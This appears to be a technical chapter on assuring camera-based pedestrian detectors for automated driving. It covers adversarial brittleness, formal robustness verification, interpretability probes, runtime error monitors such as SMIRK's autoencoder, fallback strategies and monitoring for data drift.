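A test shows how a detector responds to the images it receives. An image that differs from one of these by a few grey levels can produce a different response, and no test set is large enough to include every such variation. Proofs that cover every image within a defined range can help, as can inspection of the features a network has learned.

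### Small changes, large effects

Abrecht and colleagues cite an example of brittleness in which someone pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey and the detector reported a person, although the monkey itself had not changed. The network had apparently learned that whatever is behind a guitar is usually a person.

Cheng and colleagues measured the brittleness of a classifier for German traffic signs. After they added random noise to an image of an "end of no overtaking" sign, the classifier's confidence in the correct answer fell from 100% to 16.6%, and it classified the image as a different sign. Over the whole data set, artificial snow and adversarial changes reduced its confidence, but artificial haze and fog had little effect on it. The images were already cropped to the sign, so these results don't show whether a detector would find the sign in bad weather.

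Brittleness can also appear from one video frame to the next. Suppose a pedestrian's scores in four consecutive frames are 0.47, 0.43, 0.46 and 0.44. With SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, the detector detects the person only in the first and third frames, although the scene has hardly changed. A tracker must then determine whether the person is still there.

Adversarial changes exploit brittleness deliberately. Training shifts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the fast gradient sign method, the attack in Cheng and colleagues' test, shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it:

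x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x).

In the simple case where each of n pixels affects the output equally strongly, by w per unit of brightness, an attack that shifts every pixel by ε changes the output by n · w · ε. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change it by only √n · w · ε. With SMIRK's 361,000 pixels, the attack would change the output about 600 times as much as noise, so a detector that tolerates noise may still be easy to attack.

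An adversarial patch instead changes a few pixels by a large amount. It has to work from many distances and angles, but the attacker can print it rather than tamper with the camera's data.

### Defining local robustness

Let x be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A classifier f is locally robust at x, within a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

With ε = 2/255, each value in an image can change by up to two of the 256 levels in either direction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even this small range contains about 5³⁰⁷², or 10²¹⁴⁷, different images. A proof can cover all of these images, which are too many to test one by one.

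For detectors, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, define box stability. If b(x′) is the highest-scoring box for image x′ and t is the required overlap, then

IoU(b(x′), true box) ≥ t for every x′ within the range.

Comparing with the true box matters because a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a give-way sign in every altered version of an image is locally robust by the first definition, even though it is always wrong. The second definition assumes that there is only one object to find. The researchers, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wanted to locate a single runway during landing.

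### Bound propagation on a tiny network

Bound propagation works out how far each neuron's output can move when the input moves within its range, one layer at a time. Take a network with two pixels as inputs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
s = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1

The network reports a pedestrian if s is above zero. For the image (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.5, so it reports one. To check whether this holds for all changes of up to ε = 0.1 in each input, we let x₁ range from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5.

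1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h₂.
3. The lowest possible s is therefore 0.8 − 2 · 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1.

The bound is below zero, so the proof fails. But no image in the range reaches this bound, because h₁ = 0.8 requires x₁ = 0.5, while h₂ = 0.4 requires x₁ = 0.7. Simple intervals lose the information that both neurons depend on the same pixels.

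Linear bound propagation keeps that information by carrying formulas forward. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative here, h₂ is equal to x₁ − x₂, and

s = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.1.

The minimum is at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, where s = 0.1. This is above zero, so the network reports a pedestrian for every image in the range.

At ε = 0.12, x₁ − x₂ can be slightly negative, and h₂ may be on or off. The verifier, the program that searches for the proof, can treat these as separate cases. The lowest s is 0.02 when h₂ is on, and s is at least 0.66 when h₂ is off. Both values are positive, so the proof succeeds. The true limit is ε = 0.125, and beyond it the verifier would find a counterexample, an image in the range for which the network reports no pedestrian. Simple intervals would have given a proof only up to ε = 0.083.

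Splitting into cases can take a lot of computation, because thirty neurons that may each be on or off give up to 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. Verifiers therefore bound the outputs of most such neurons between straight lines and split only where the resulting bounds are too loose.

A similar problem arises with bounding boxes. Suppose the true box is 40 by 100 pixels and bound propagation shows that each edge of the predicted box stays within three pixels of the correct position. Calculating the overlap and the areas separately pairs the smallest overlap with the largest box and gives an IoU of at least 0.56. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst case always has every edge at one end of its range, so a program only needs to check 16 boxes. The lowest IoU among them is 0.80, so if the requirement is 0.7, only the exact method can prove that the predicted box meets it.

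They applied this to two small networks that output only the four coordinates of one box. For the runway network, they used 40 synthetic clear-weather images of 256 by 256 pixels. Their largest noise level was 0.002, which is about half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and real camera noise can easily exceed that.

### Fog as a single number

Fog changes pixels by far more than a few grey levels, but it changes them all in a similar way. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model it with one number, ε, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for a uniform surface in the haze colour C:

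x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C.

Suppose a jacket has a brightness of 0.2, the road behind it 0.4 and the haze 0.8. At ε = 0.5, the jacket rises to 0.5 and the road to 0.6, so the contrast between them halves. Although the jacket has changed by about 77 grey levels, every pixel depends on the same ε, so the verifier only has to search along a single line of images instead of a box with thousands of dimensions.

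For each image, DeepCert looks for the lowest haze level ε at which the network makes a mistake. It starts at 0.5 and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. At each step it can either test the image at that level or use a verifier to try to prove that the network is correct at every level up to that one. Plotting accuracy against ε gives a curve for the whole network.

In a comparison of six classifiers for speed-limit signs, the most accurate one on clear images, at 98.8%, fell behind the runner-up once the haze level exceeded about 0.7. Another classifier coped relatively well with haze but badly with changes in contrast, so a single ranking would not cover all conditions. Results under haze can also be misleading. Two networks assigned the same speed limit to a blank, haze-coloured image, so haze appeared not to affect their recognition of signs with that limit.

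Robustness to arbitrary small pixel changes did not reliably predict robustness to haze. For one sign, network 1B tolerated pixel changes up to 0.006, compared with only 0.002 for network 1A, but 1A tolerated more haze, up to 0.62 compared with 0.53 for 1B.

For 30 speed-limit signs, testing and proof gave the same haze limits. In a second study, on small photographs of vehicles and animals, the two methods gave different limits for one picture of a truck. Testing put the first mistake at a haze level of 0.365, but the verifier found one at 0.072, where the network classified the truck as a car. The network was correct again by 0.18, so the halving search used in testing had skipped the whole faulty region. The proofs covered only the simplest networks in each study. The network that misclassified the truck was right on just 49% of clear images. The researchers tested the more accurate convolutional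 networks but did not verify them.

For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues propose checking such a curve against the requirement that mean average precision stay at 0.90 or above. In their plot, which is illustrative and not measured from a real detector, the score crosses this limit at ε = 0.5. If the fog expected in normal operation stays below that level, the team can argue that the detector meets the robustness requirement.

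To use a real curve, the team would also have to convert ε into visibility, which depends on distance. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of a light beam remains. In uniform fog, an object at distance d therefore has

1 − ε = 0.05^(d/V).

For a sign 80 metres away, ε = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. In the same fog, a sign 20 metres away has an ε of 0.16. DeepCert applies one ε to the whole image, which is reasonable for a cropped sign but not for a road scene with objects at many distances. A careful team would compare the curve with recordings made in fog where the visibility was measured.

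### What verifiers could prove by 2026

An annual competition shows the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting into cases.

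| Network | Input | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice for aircraft | 5 numbers | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, image classifier with 138 million parameters | 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLOv2 detector | 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 32 × 32 pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | Up to 64 × 64 pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

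In 2025, Paterson and colleagues wrote that formal verification did not yet scale to many industrial networks. The VGG16 result shows that the number of parameters is not the only obstacle, since SMIRK's detector has only 7.5 million. The type of network, the size of the permitted change and the property being proved also matter. Nobody proved any property for the three traffic-sign classifiers, although one of them classified 96% of German test images correctly.

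The YOLO result is the closest to pedestrian detection, but it is still far from it. SMIRK's images have more than 130 times as many pixels as the YOLO problem's. The α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed this set of problems, replaced most of the original YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and trained it on adversarial images. The team defined the property on the network's raw output, before duplicate boxes are removed. The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the object with enough confidence. It doesn't limit false positives, so a detector that also drew boxes around nothing could pass.

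Networks that are easier to verify may also be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness. On 32-by-32-pixel images, the best of them classified 83.5% correctly when ε was 2/255 but was provably robust on only 66.0%. The verifier failed to settle another 6.6% within 1,000 seconds each. For ε = 8/255, a network of the same design reached only 57.2% accuracy, and 35.5% with proof. (Ordinary adversarial training can also reduce accuracy, but it doesn't provide a proof.)

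Verifiers themselves contain errors. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, made none. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

The competition can't catch every false proof. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. These problems are poorly suited to exposing false proofs because their designers had already removed most cases with counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. A team that relies on a proof could run a second verifier, or use one that outputs a record of its reasoning steps for an independent program to check. The organisers hope to require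 such records eventually.

### What a proof leaves open

A local robustness proof covers only the chosen images and the chosen changes to them, so it may not cover even the next video frame. If a dark jacket with a brightness of 0.2 shifts by one pixel against a background with a brightness of 0.8, a pixel at its edge changes by 153 grey levels. A proof for changes of up to two grey levels does not apply to that frame, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two frames.

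Proofs for 10,000 images therefore cover only a sample. Each proof provides more information about its image than a test does, but the team still needs statistics to generalise the results to driving on the road. Zhao and colleagues use such proofs to support the initial confidence from which their statistical method starts, but consider them insufficient on their own to justify a claim about the safety of the whole system.

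Paterson and colleagues also want a safety argument to justify that the property captures the intent of the requirement, and that the mathematical model adequately represents the network and its environment. The property can miss that intent if ε covers haze but the danger is spray from a lorry. The model can misrepresent the network if the team verifies a 32-bit version and installs an 8-bit one. Even without that conversion, the two can differ because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results.

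Proofs can cover a much larger share of the possible inputs when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities instead of pixels. Cheng and colleagues describe a network that receives up to ten boxes around detected vehicles and selects the one to follow. Their tool checks whether any permitted combination of boxes could make the network select an input slot that contains no box. The check applies regardless of the image, but it depends on the network that detects vehicles in camera images supplying the right boxes.

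### Looking inside the network

Neither tests nor proofs explain why a detector recognises a pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues treat this incomprehensibility as a safety concern because engineers need to understand the source of an error to argue that they have dealt with it. The features a network learns are mostly counterintuitive to people, and its many layers of non-linear functions obscure how those features lead to an output. As a result, evaluation is largely limited to statistical tests that treat the network as a black box.

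A simple inspection method is to cover parts of an image with a grey square and record how the detector's score changes. If covering a stop sign makes no difference but covering the pole does, the network has learned the wrong feature. However, the grey square is itself an unusual input and may lower the score for that reason alone.

In concept-based analysis, engineers choose a concept, such as a wheel, and run images with and without wheels through the network. They record one layer's activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two groups. If the probe works on new images, that layer contains information about wheels.

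A successful probe does not show that the detector uses the information the probe finds. Suppose one neuron, a₁, responds to wheels, another, a₂, responds to heads, and the pedestrian score is 0 · a₁ + 1 · a₂. A probe could identify wheels perfectly from a₁, although a₁ has no effect on the score. Engineers therefore also need to change the activations and observe the output. If strengthening the wheel signal lowers the pedestrian score, the detector may miss wheelchair users, which the engineers can test with images of wheelchair users.

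It is debatable how strongly such findings can support a safety argument. Cheng and colleagues set two goals for the training phase, a sufficient rate of correct results and an understanding of the network's decisions. For object detectors, they support the second goal with measures of interpretation precision and sensitivity to occlusion. They also record patterns of neuron activity during training for use by a runtime monitor. Abrecht and colleagues are more sceptical and hold that people can't interpret most of a network's features.

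The sceptical view is safer for a release decision, because a probe only finds concepts that someone thought to look for, and a sensible explanation of one detection does not rule out a dangerous shortcut in another. Inspection is more convincing when it reveals a fault that testers can reproduce. Its findings also apply only to the weights that were inspected. D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks that differ only in their random seed can have equal scores but different weaknesses, so a team has to repeat the inspection after every retraining.

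## Monitoring each result during operation

Tests, proofs and inspections take place before release. Once a detector is in use, its input images have no labels, so software cannot compare its boxes with the correct ones. A runtime monitor is a component that instead checks the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs for signs that a result may be wrong, and can reject that result.

### What a monitor can check

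*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes four indirect ways to find errors: comparing sensors, applying knowledge such as the laws of physics, checking for consistency over time, and observing the network's internal activity. A monitor can also check whether the input is unusual.

| What the monitor checks | Sign of a possible error | What it can overlook |
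|---|---|---|
| Input | The image is unlike the training images or comes from outside the ODD | Errors on ordinary images |
| Inner activations | The network's state is unlike any state during training | Errors in which the state looks normal |
| Plausibility | The object could not exist at that place or size | A believable box around a cone |
| Consistency over time | An object vanishes or changes class | A person the network never detects |
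| Other sensors | Two sensors disagree | Conditions that affect both |

The network's own confidence score is the easiest sign of a result's reliability to obtain, but its calibration fails on unfamiliar inputs. When Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave about 4,000 of them a score of 0.95 or more for some digit.

### Unusual images and poor reconstructions

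Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple input monitor for a network that detects runways during landing:

1. They measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges in every training image.
2. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and marked off its extremes, for example the outermost 1%.
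3. In use, the monitor measures the same four properties and rejects any image with an extreme value.

They also checked the ODD directly by comparing the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path. Neither check would detect a cow on the runway in an otherwise normal picture.

SMIRK's autoencoder examines the detected object more closely. It takes the pixels inside the detector's box, stretches them to the average shape of a pedestrian's box, compresses them to 1,024 numbers and rebuilds the picture from those. Training on the development images taught it to rebuild pedestrians well, so an unfamiliar object should come out worse. For n pixel values x and rebuilt values x′, the reconstruction error is

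(1/n) · [(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²].

SMIRK rejects a detection if the error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every rebuilt value is off by 0.05, the error is 0.0025 and the detection passes. If every value is off by 0.08, the error is 0.0064 and SMIRK rejects it.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes because the background dominated the average error. For example, if an object fills 1% of the image and has an error of 0.02 per pixel, and the background has an error of 0.002, the average is only about 0.0022.

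The developers set the threshold so that the number of rejected validation samples roughly matched the number of outliers. Similar numbers don't show that the autoencoder rejected the right samples. At close range it could not reliably tell cylinders from people, probably because few training images showed pedestrians that near, so the developers switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres.

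### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed recording which neurons are active when the network processes its training data. Cheng and colleagues included the method in nn-dependability-kit as the evidence for the operation phase. It works as follows:

1. After training, engineers choose a layer and run the training images through the frozen network again.
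2. For each image, they write 1 for every neuron in that layer with an output above zero and 0 for every other neuron. Six neurons might give 110010.
3. They store all the patterns that occur.
4. In use, the monitor computes the pattern for each new image and counts the positions in which it differs from the nearest stored pattern. This count is the Hamming distance.
5. If the distance exceeds a limit, the monitor warns that the training data do not support the decision.

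Suppose the stored patterns are 110010, 110110 and 100010, and the limit is one differing position. The new pattern 111010 differs from the first in one position, so it passes. The pattern 001101 differs from every stored pattern in at least five positions, so it triggers a warning.

With 40 neurons and a limit of 2, each stored pattern stands for 821 patterns that the monitor accepts. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but makes the monitor accept more states that never occurred in training. The toolkit stores these large sets compactly as binary decision diagrams, in which a pattern can be looked up in time proportional to the number of neurons.

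Recording only "on" or "off" discards how strongly a neuron responds. Another kind of monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron in training and rejects anything outside these ranges. This can miss unusual combinations of values. If two neurons always rise and fall together between 1 and 9 in training, the monitor still accepts a value of 1 for one neuron and 9 for the other, although this combination never occurred. Grouping similar activations and storing separate ranges for each group reduces this problem.

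*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a result if the network's inner representation lacks the meaningful features that its predictions have been shown to rely on. An image can look normal and produce a confident output without activating those features. The method depends on engineers having identified the features correctly.

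### Plausibility, time and other sensors

SMIRK's rules reject pedestrians in mid-air. A similar rule can check a person's height. For a level camera on a flat road, the estimated height is

camera height · (height of the box / distance from the horizon to the bottom of the box),

with both distances in the fraction measured in pixels. Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres above the road. A box 90 pixels high that ends 60 pixels below the horizon implies a person 1.8 metres tall. If the same box ends only 20 pixels below the horizon, the person would have to be 5.4 metres tall, so the monitor rejects it. On a hill the calculation can be wrong, and the monitor may reject a real person.

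In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) turned a written requirement for consistency over time into a monitor. While a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector must report them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor counts the failures among recent frames. If it tracked 20 frames, it would raise an alarm at the third failure. In one simulated run, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, which triggered an alarm.

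The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. In 100 difficult runs, the detector violated the requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% per run. If each run represented one minute of driving, a rate of 3.6% would mean about two false alarms an hour.

The detection rate is high partly because Yang and Wang used the same requirement to define a failure and to design the monitor. In both failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule for pedestrians did not apply.

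Waiting for several frames also costs distance. At 70 km/h, a car travels almost six metres in three frames at ten frames per second.

A monitor can compare two sensors by converting their detections into positions on the road, pairing those that are close together and flagging any left unpaired. This can reveal a person whom the camera network has never detected. But the system still has to decide how to respond when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of people and each report a nonexistent person in 1% of scenes, with independent errors. If the car brakes only when both report someone, it misses almost 10% of people but rarely brakes unnecessarily. If it brakes when either reports someone, it misses only 0.25% of people but brakes unnecessarily in about 2% of scenes. Thick fog affects both sensors, so their errors would not be independent in those conditions.

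SMIRK's radar is less useful for finding errors because it can't tell a person from a cone. If the radar detects an object but the camera doesn't, that isn't a sign of an error, and SMIRK treats the object as a non-pedestrian.

### Catching errors and spotting the unfamiliar

A monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs is useful only to the extent that those inputs cause errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, from out-of-model-scope inputs, which the network gets wrong. The two groups overlap only partly, because a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and can fail on a familiar one.

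One of their examples shows how large the difference can be. A network classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose a monitor separates the two sets perfectly, accepting every ordinary image and rejecting every brightened one. With equal numbers of both, it would catch about three-quarters of the errors and miss the rest, which are all on ordinary images. About four in five of its alarms would be for images the network had classified correctly.

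Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. They found that good results at spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety and were not a reliable way to pick the monitor that caught errors best. Monitors also improved when engineers built them without the training images that the network got wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, therefore defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

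*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced three measures for this purpose. Safety gain is the benefit from the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the performance lost through unnecessary rejections. Dario and colleagues applied simple versions of these to their runway detector, a small YOLO network that made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The table converts their results to counts per 1,000 images. The last column can be calculated from the others.

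| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| Unusual images | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| Inner activations | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would be right in about 20% of its alarms, because the network is wrong on about 20% of images. The first two monitors were hardly better. The activation monitor, which used value ranges, did clearly better. Together, the three monitors caught almost half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and the error rate among the images they accepted only fell from 20% to 18%. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other but conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

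The ranking changed on degraded images. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor for unusual images rejected all of these errors, while the activation monitor caught only about 6% of them. Under the thickest fog, the monitor for unusual images caught nearly every error but rejected 95% of all images, although the detector was still right on 71%. A team therefore needs to know which conditions its vehicle will meet before choosing between monitors.

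The fuzzy-logic monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses conditions such as weather, scene, time of day, brightness and contrast to predict whether a camera detector will miss an object. It groups similar conditions, with gradual rather than sharp boundaries between groups, and learns a readable rule for each group. Training produced ten rules, two of which marked conditions as unreliable. One of those two rules described a clear night on a city street with very low brightness and contrast. An engineer can read such a rule and exclude the condition from the ODD, which is harder with a monitor that is itself a neural network.

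It performed less well as a runtime monitor. The table gives hazardous misses (missed objects in the region ahead of the car) as shares of the validation images.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

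The fuzzy-logic monitor caught no hazardous misses and left the highest residual hazard of the five monitors. It rarely interrupted the system, but these figures don't support the paper's claim of a better increase in safety. They also don't reliably rank the monitors, because the rates correspond to only about 13 hazardous misses. The neural network caught most of these misses by rejecting more than three-quarters of all images.

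Image counts also don't show whether a rejection prevented an accident or caused one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes evaluations that run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, and record both the dangerous behaviour it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor can score well in a test with equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs and still raise mostly false alarms on the road. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and a monitor detects 95% of novel inputs but also rejects 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. The share of alarms that are right is

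95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

About 98% of its alarms are therefore false. At ten images per second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the network also handles half of the novel inputs correctly, only about 1% of alarms concern a novel input that the network gets wrong.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% instead of 5%. Requiring an alarm in two consecutive images would raise the share of correct alarms to 27% if the results were independent, but they usually aren't, because a coat that looks unusual in one image will probably look unusual in the next.

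The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct also depends on where the monitor is placed in the system. SMIRK's monitor only checks objects that the radar has identified as on a collision course and the camera has classified as pedestrians. If half of those objects were cones, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

In practice, nobody can measure the 95% detection rate across all out-of-scope inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that a team can measure false alarms on ordinary data but has no representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so it can only compare monitors on the novel inputs it has. Simpler checks are easier to quantify. For example, if half of all out-of-scope cases occur because the vehicle has left Germany, and a location check recognises 99% of those,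 it catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases.

### How SMIRK's monitor affected detection

SMIRK's anomaly detector greatly reduced false positives on the verification data, but it also rejected many real pedestrians. These are the results within 80 metres:

| Measure | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| False positives per image | 0.21% | 0.015% |
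| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor rejected every simple shape, but for each false positive it removed, it added nine misses.

All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres, and 92% of them involved one man, a construction worker who did not appear in the training data. He was the only man in the male slice, which excludes the child, and misses in that slice rose from 54 to 2,600. The woman and the child were also absent from the training data, but the monitor added only 13 misses for her and 203 for the child, so absence from training doesn't explain the difference. Something about the man's appearance, perhaps his work clothes, must have been harder to reconstruct.

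The overall miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2%, below the 7% limit. But the construction worker appears in roughly 29,000 of those images, so the miss rate for him was about 9%. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome slice and show that it meets the requirements. The construction worker slice would have failed the same check with the monitor on.

The 2.3% in the last row of the table also exceeds SMIRK's limit of 1% for such sequences. It passes in the published evaluation because the limit there is 3%. These problems were not apparent in the internal test data, where the monitor added only 20 misses.

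SMIRK brakes only if every check in its chain succeeds, so a rejection by the monitor cancels automatic braking and leaves only the driver to brake. The monitor can prevent ghost braking this way, but it can't recover a pedestrian whom the detector missed, and every real person it rejects becomes another miss.

Whether the monitor does more good than harm depends on how many of the objects the radar detects are pedestrians. On these data, the monitor reduced false positives on images without a pedestrian from 5.2% to zero, but raised misses on images with one from 0.14% to 1.95%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the monitor helps when more than about 26% of the detected objects are not pedestrians. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false positive, that share must exceed about 76%. Both thresholds assume that other objects look like SMIRK's cubes and pyramids.

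SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after it rejects an object once, it ignores all later detections of that object. Suppose the monitor rejects a person in 9% of images, independently each time. Without the rule, one rejection would delay braking by a tenth of a second, and the chance of five rejections in a row would be about 6 in a million. With the rule, a rejection in the first image means the car never brakes for that person, even at five metres, where the developers no longer trust the autoencoder to make a new rejection.

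The rule does help with objects other than people. If the monitor rejects a cone in 95% of images, again independently, the cone has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten images. The rule reduces this chance to 5%, because the cone has to pass in the first image. Borg and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that the ODD allows only one object in each scene. In ordinary traffic, the software would also have to keep track of which object it had rejected, and a tracking error could transfer the rejection from a cone to a person.

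In the system tests, SMIRK began to brake in all eight runs with the construction worker. Even with a 9% chance of rejection in each run, SMIRK would have a 47% chance of braking in all eight, so the tests provide little evidence about the risk. Running many more scenarios with the construction worker, with the monitor on and off, would show how often a rejection leads to a collision.

### Fallbacks and their own hazards

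After an alarm, ignoring the rejected result is not always the safest choice for the vehicle. Yang and Wang describe three alternatives: switching to a backup component, continuing with reduced performance (for example, at a lower speed), and making a controlled stop.

*A second sensor or component* lets the vehicle continue if the backup does not fail for the same reason as the first. Lidar can replace a camera dazzled by the sun, but it may be little help in thick fog. A second camera network trained on the same images may miss the same construction worker. A backup can also be too crude for the task. If SMIRK relied on its radar alone, it would brake for every cone and bush in the car's path.

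*Reducing speed* suits conditions that last, such as fog or low light. Slowing from 70 to 50 km/h cuts the braking distance on dry asphalt from about 24 to 12 metres. Slowing down does little to protect a person already 15 metres ahead, and it can be dangerous on a motorway. A lorry at 90 km/h gains 11 metres every second on a car travelling at 50 km/h, so a lorry driver who notices the car 100 metres ahead has about nine seconds to react.

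*A safe stop* is appropriate when the vehicle can no longer rely on its perception and has somewhere to stop. Stopping in a tunnel, on a level crossing or just beyond a bend can itself cause an accident. Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, but a car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs 14 seconds to stop from 100 km/h. During that time it still has to steer and avoid people, which requires working perception. A monitor with many false alarms would often expose the vehicle to these dangers unnecessarily.

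Handing control to a driver is similarly limited, because it works only if the driver is already attentive or has time to understand the situation. The operator in Tempe looked up about one second before impact, when a warning would have helped little.

How hard the car brakes can depend on how certain the system is. SMIRK currently brakes at full power or not at all. When the camera detects a pedestrian but the anomaly detector rejects the image, the car could warn the driver and brake gently. With SMIRK's four-second trigger, braking at 2.5 m/s² would stop a car travelling at 70 km/h before it reached a stationary person. If the object turned out to be a cone, gentle braking would also give a driver behind more time to react than an emergency stop.

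## Field monitoring, updates and return to earlier phases

Field monitoring uses data from a whole fleet over weeks or months to find out whether the evidence gathered before release still applies, whereas a runtime monitor checks one result at a time. Abrecht and colleagues explain that clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires field monitoring so that manufacturers can check their risk estimates and find new risks as the vehicle's surroundings change.

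### Why the evidence ages

Distribution shift happens at different speeds. Weather changes with the seasons, sensors degrade as they age, and fashion and technology change what people wear and ride. If a team tested a detector only between April and September, for example, it has no evidence of how well the detector recognizes pedestrians in heavy coats on snow.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines a *covariate shift* as a change in the inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and correct labels, p(y|x), stays the same. Winter coats cause a covariate shift because they change how pedestrians look but not their correct label. In a *semantic shift*, the distribution of the labels changes, as when electric scooters become common.

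Covariate shift alone can greatly reduce performance. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a sharp drop when a detector trained on daytime images was used at night.

Traffic can also change within weeks. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares road-test data from week to week and identifies several causes of shift. Large vehicles cut in more often, and temporary road changes made the test car slow down. The data also contained more U-turns, but these came from new test routes rather than a change in the world.

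### Detecting drift without labels

A two-sample test can show that the inputs have changed even if nobody has labelled them. Suppose a team has 1,000 scenes recorded before release and 1,000 from last week. A simple version of the test works as follows:

1. A network turns each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes.
2. The team measures the distance between the average embeddings of the two groups, which might be 0.30.
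3. Software mixes all 2,000 scenes, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the distance again. It does this 999 times.
4. If four of the random splits reach 0.30, the probability of so large a distance by chance is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%.
5. Engineers look at the kinds of scene that have become more common and work out the cause.

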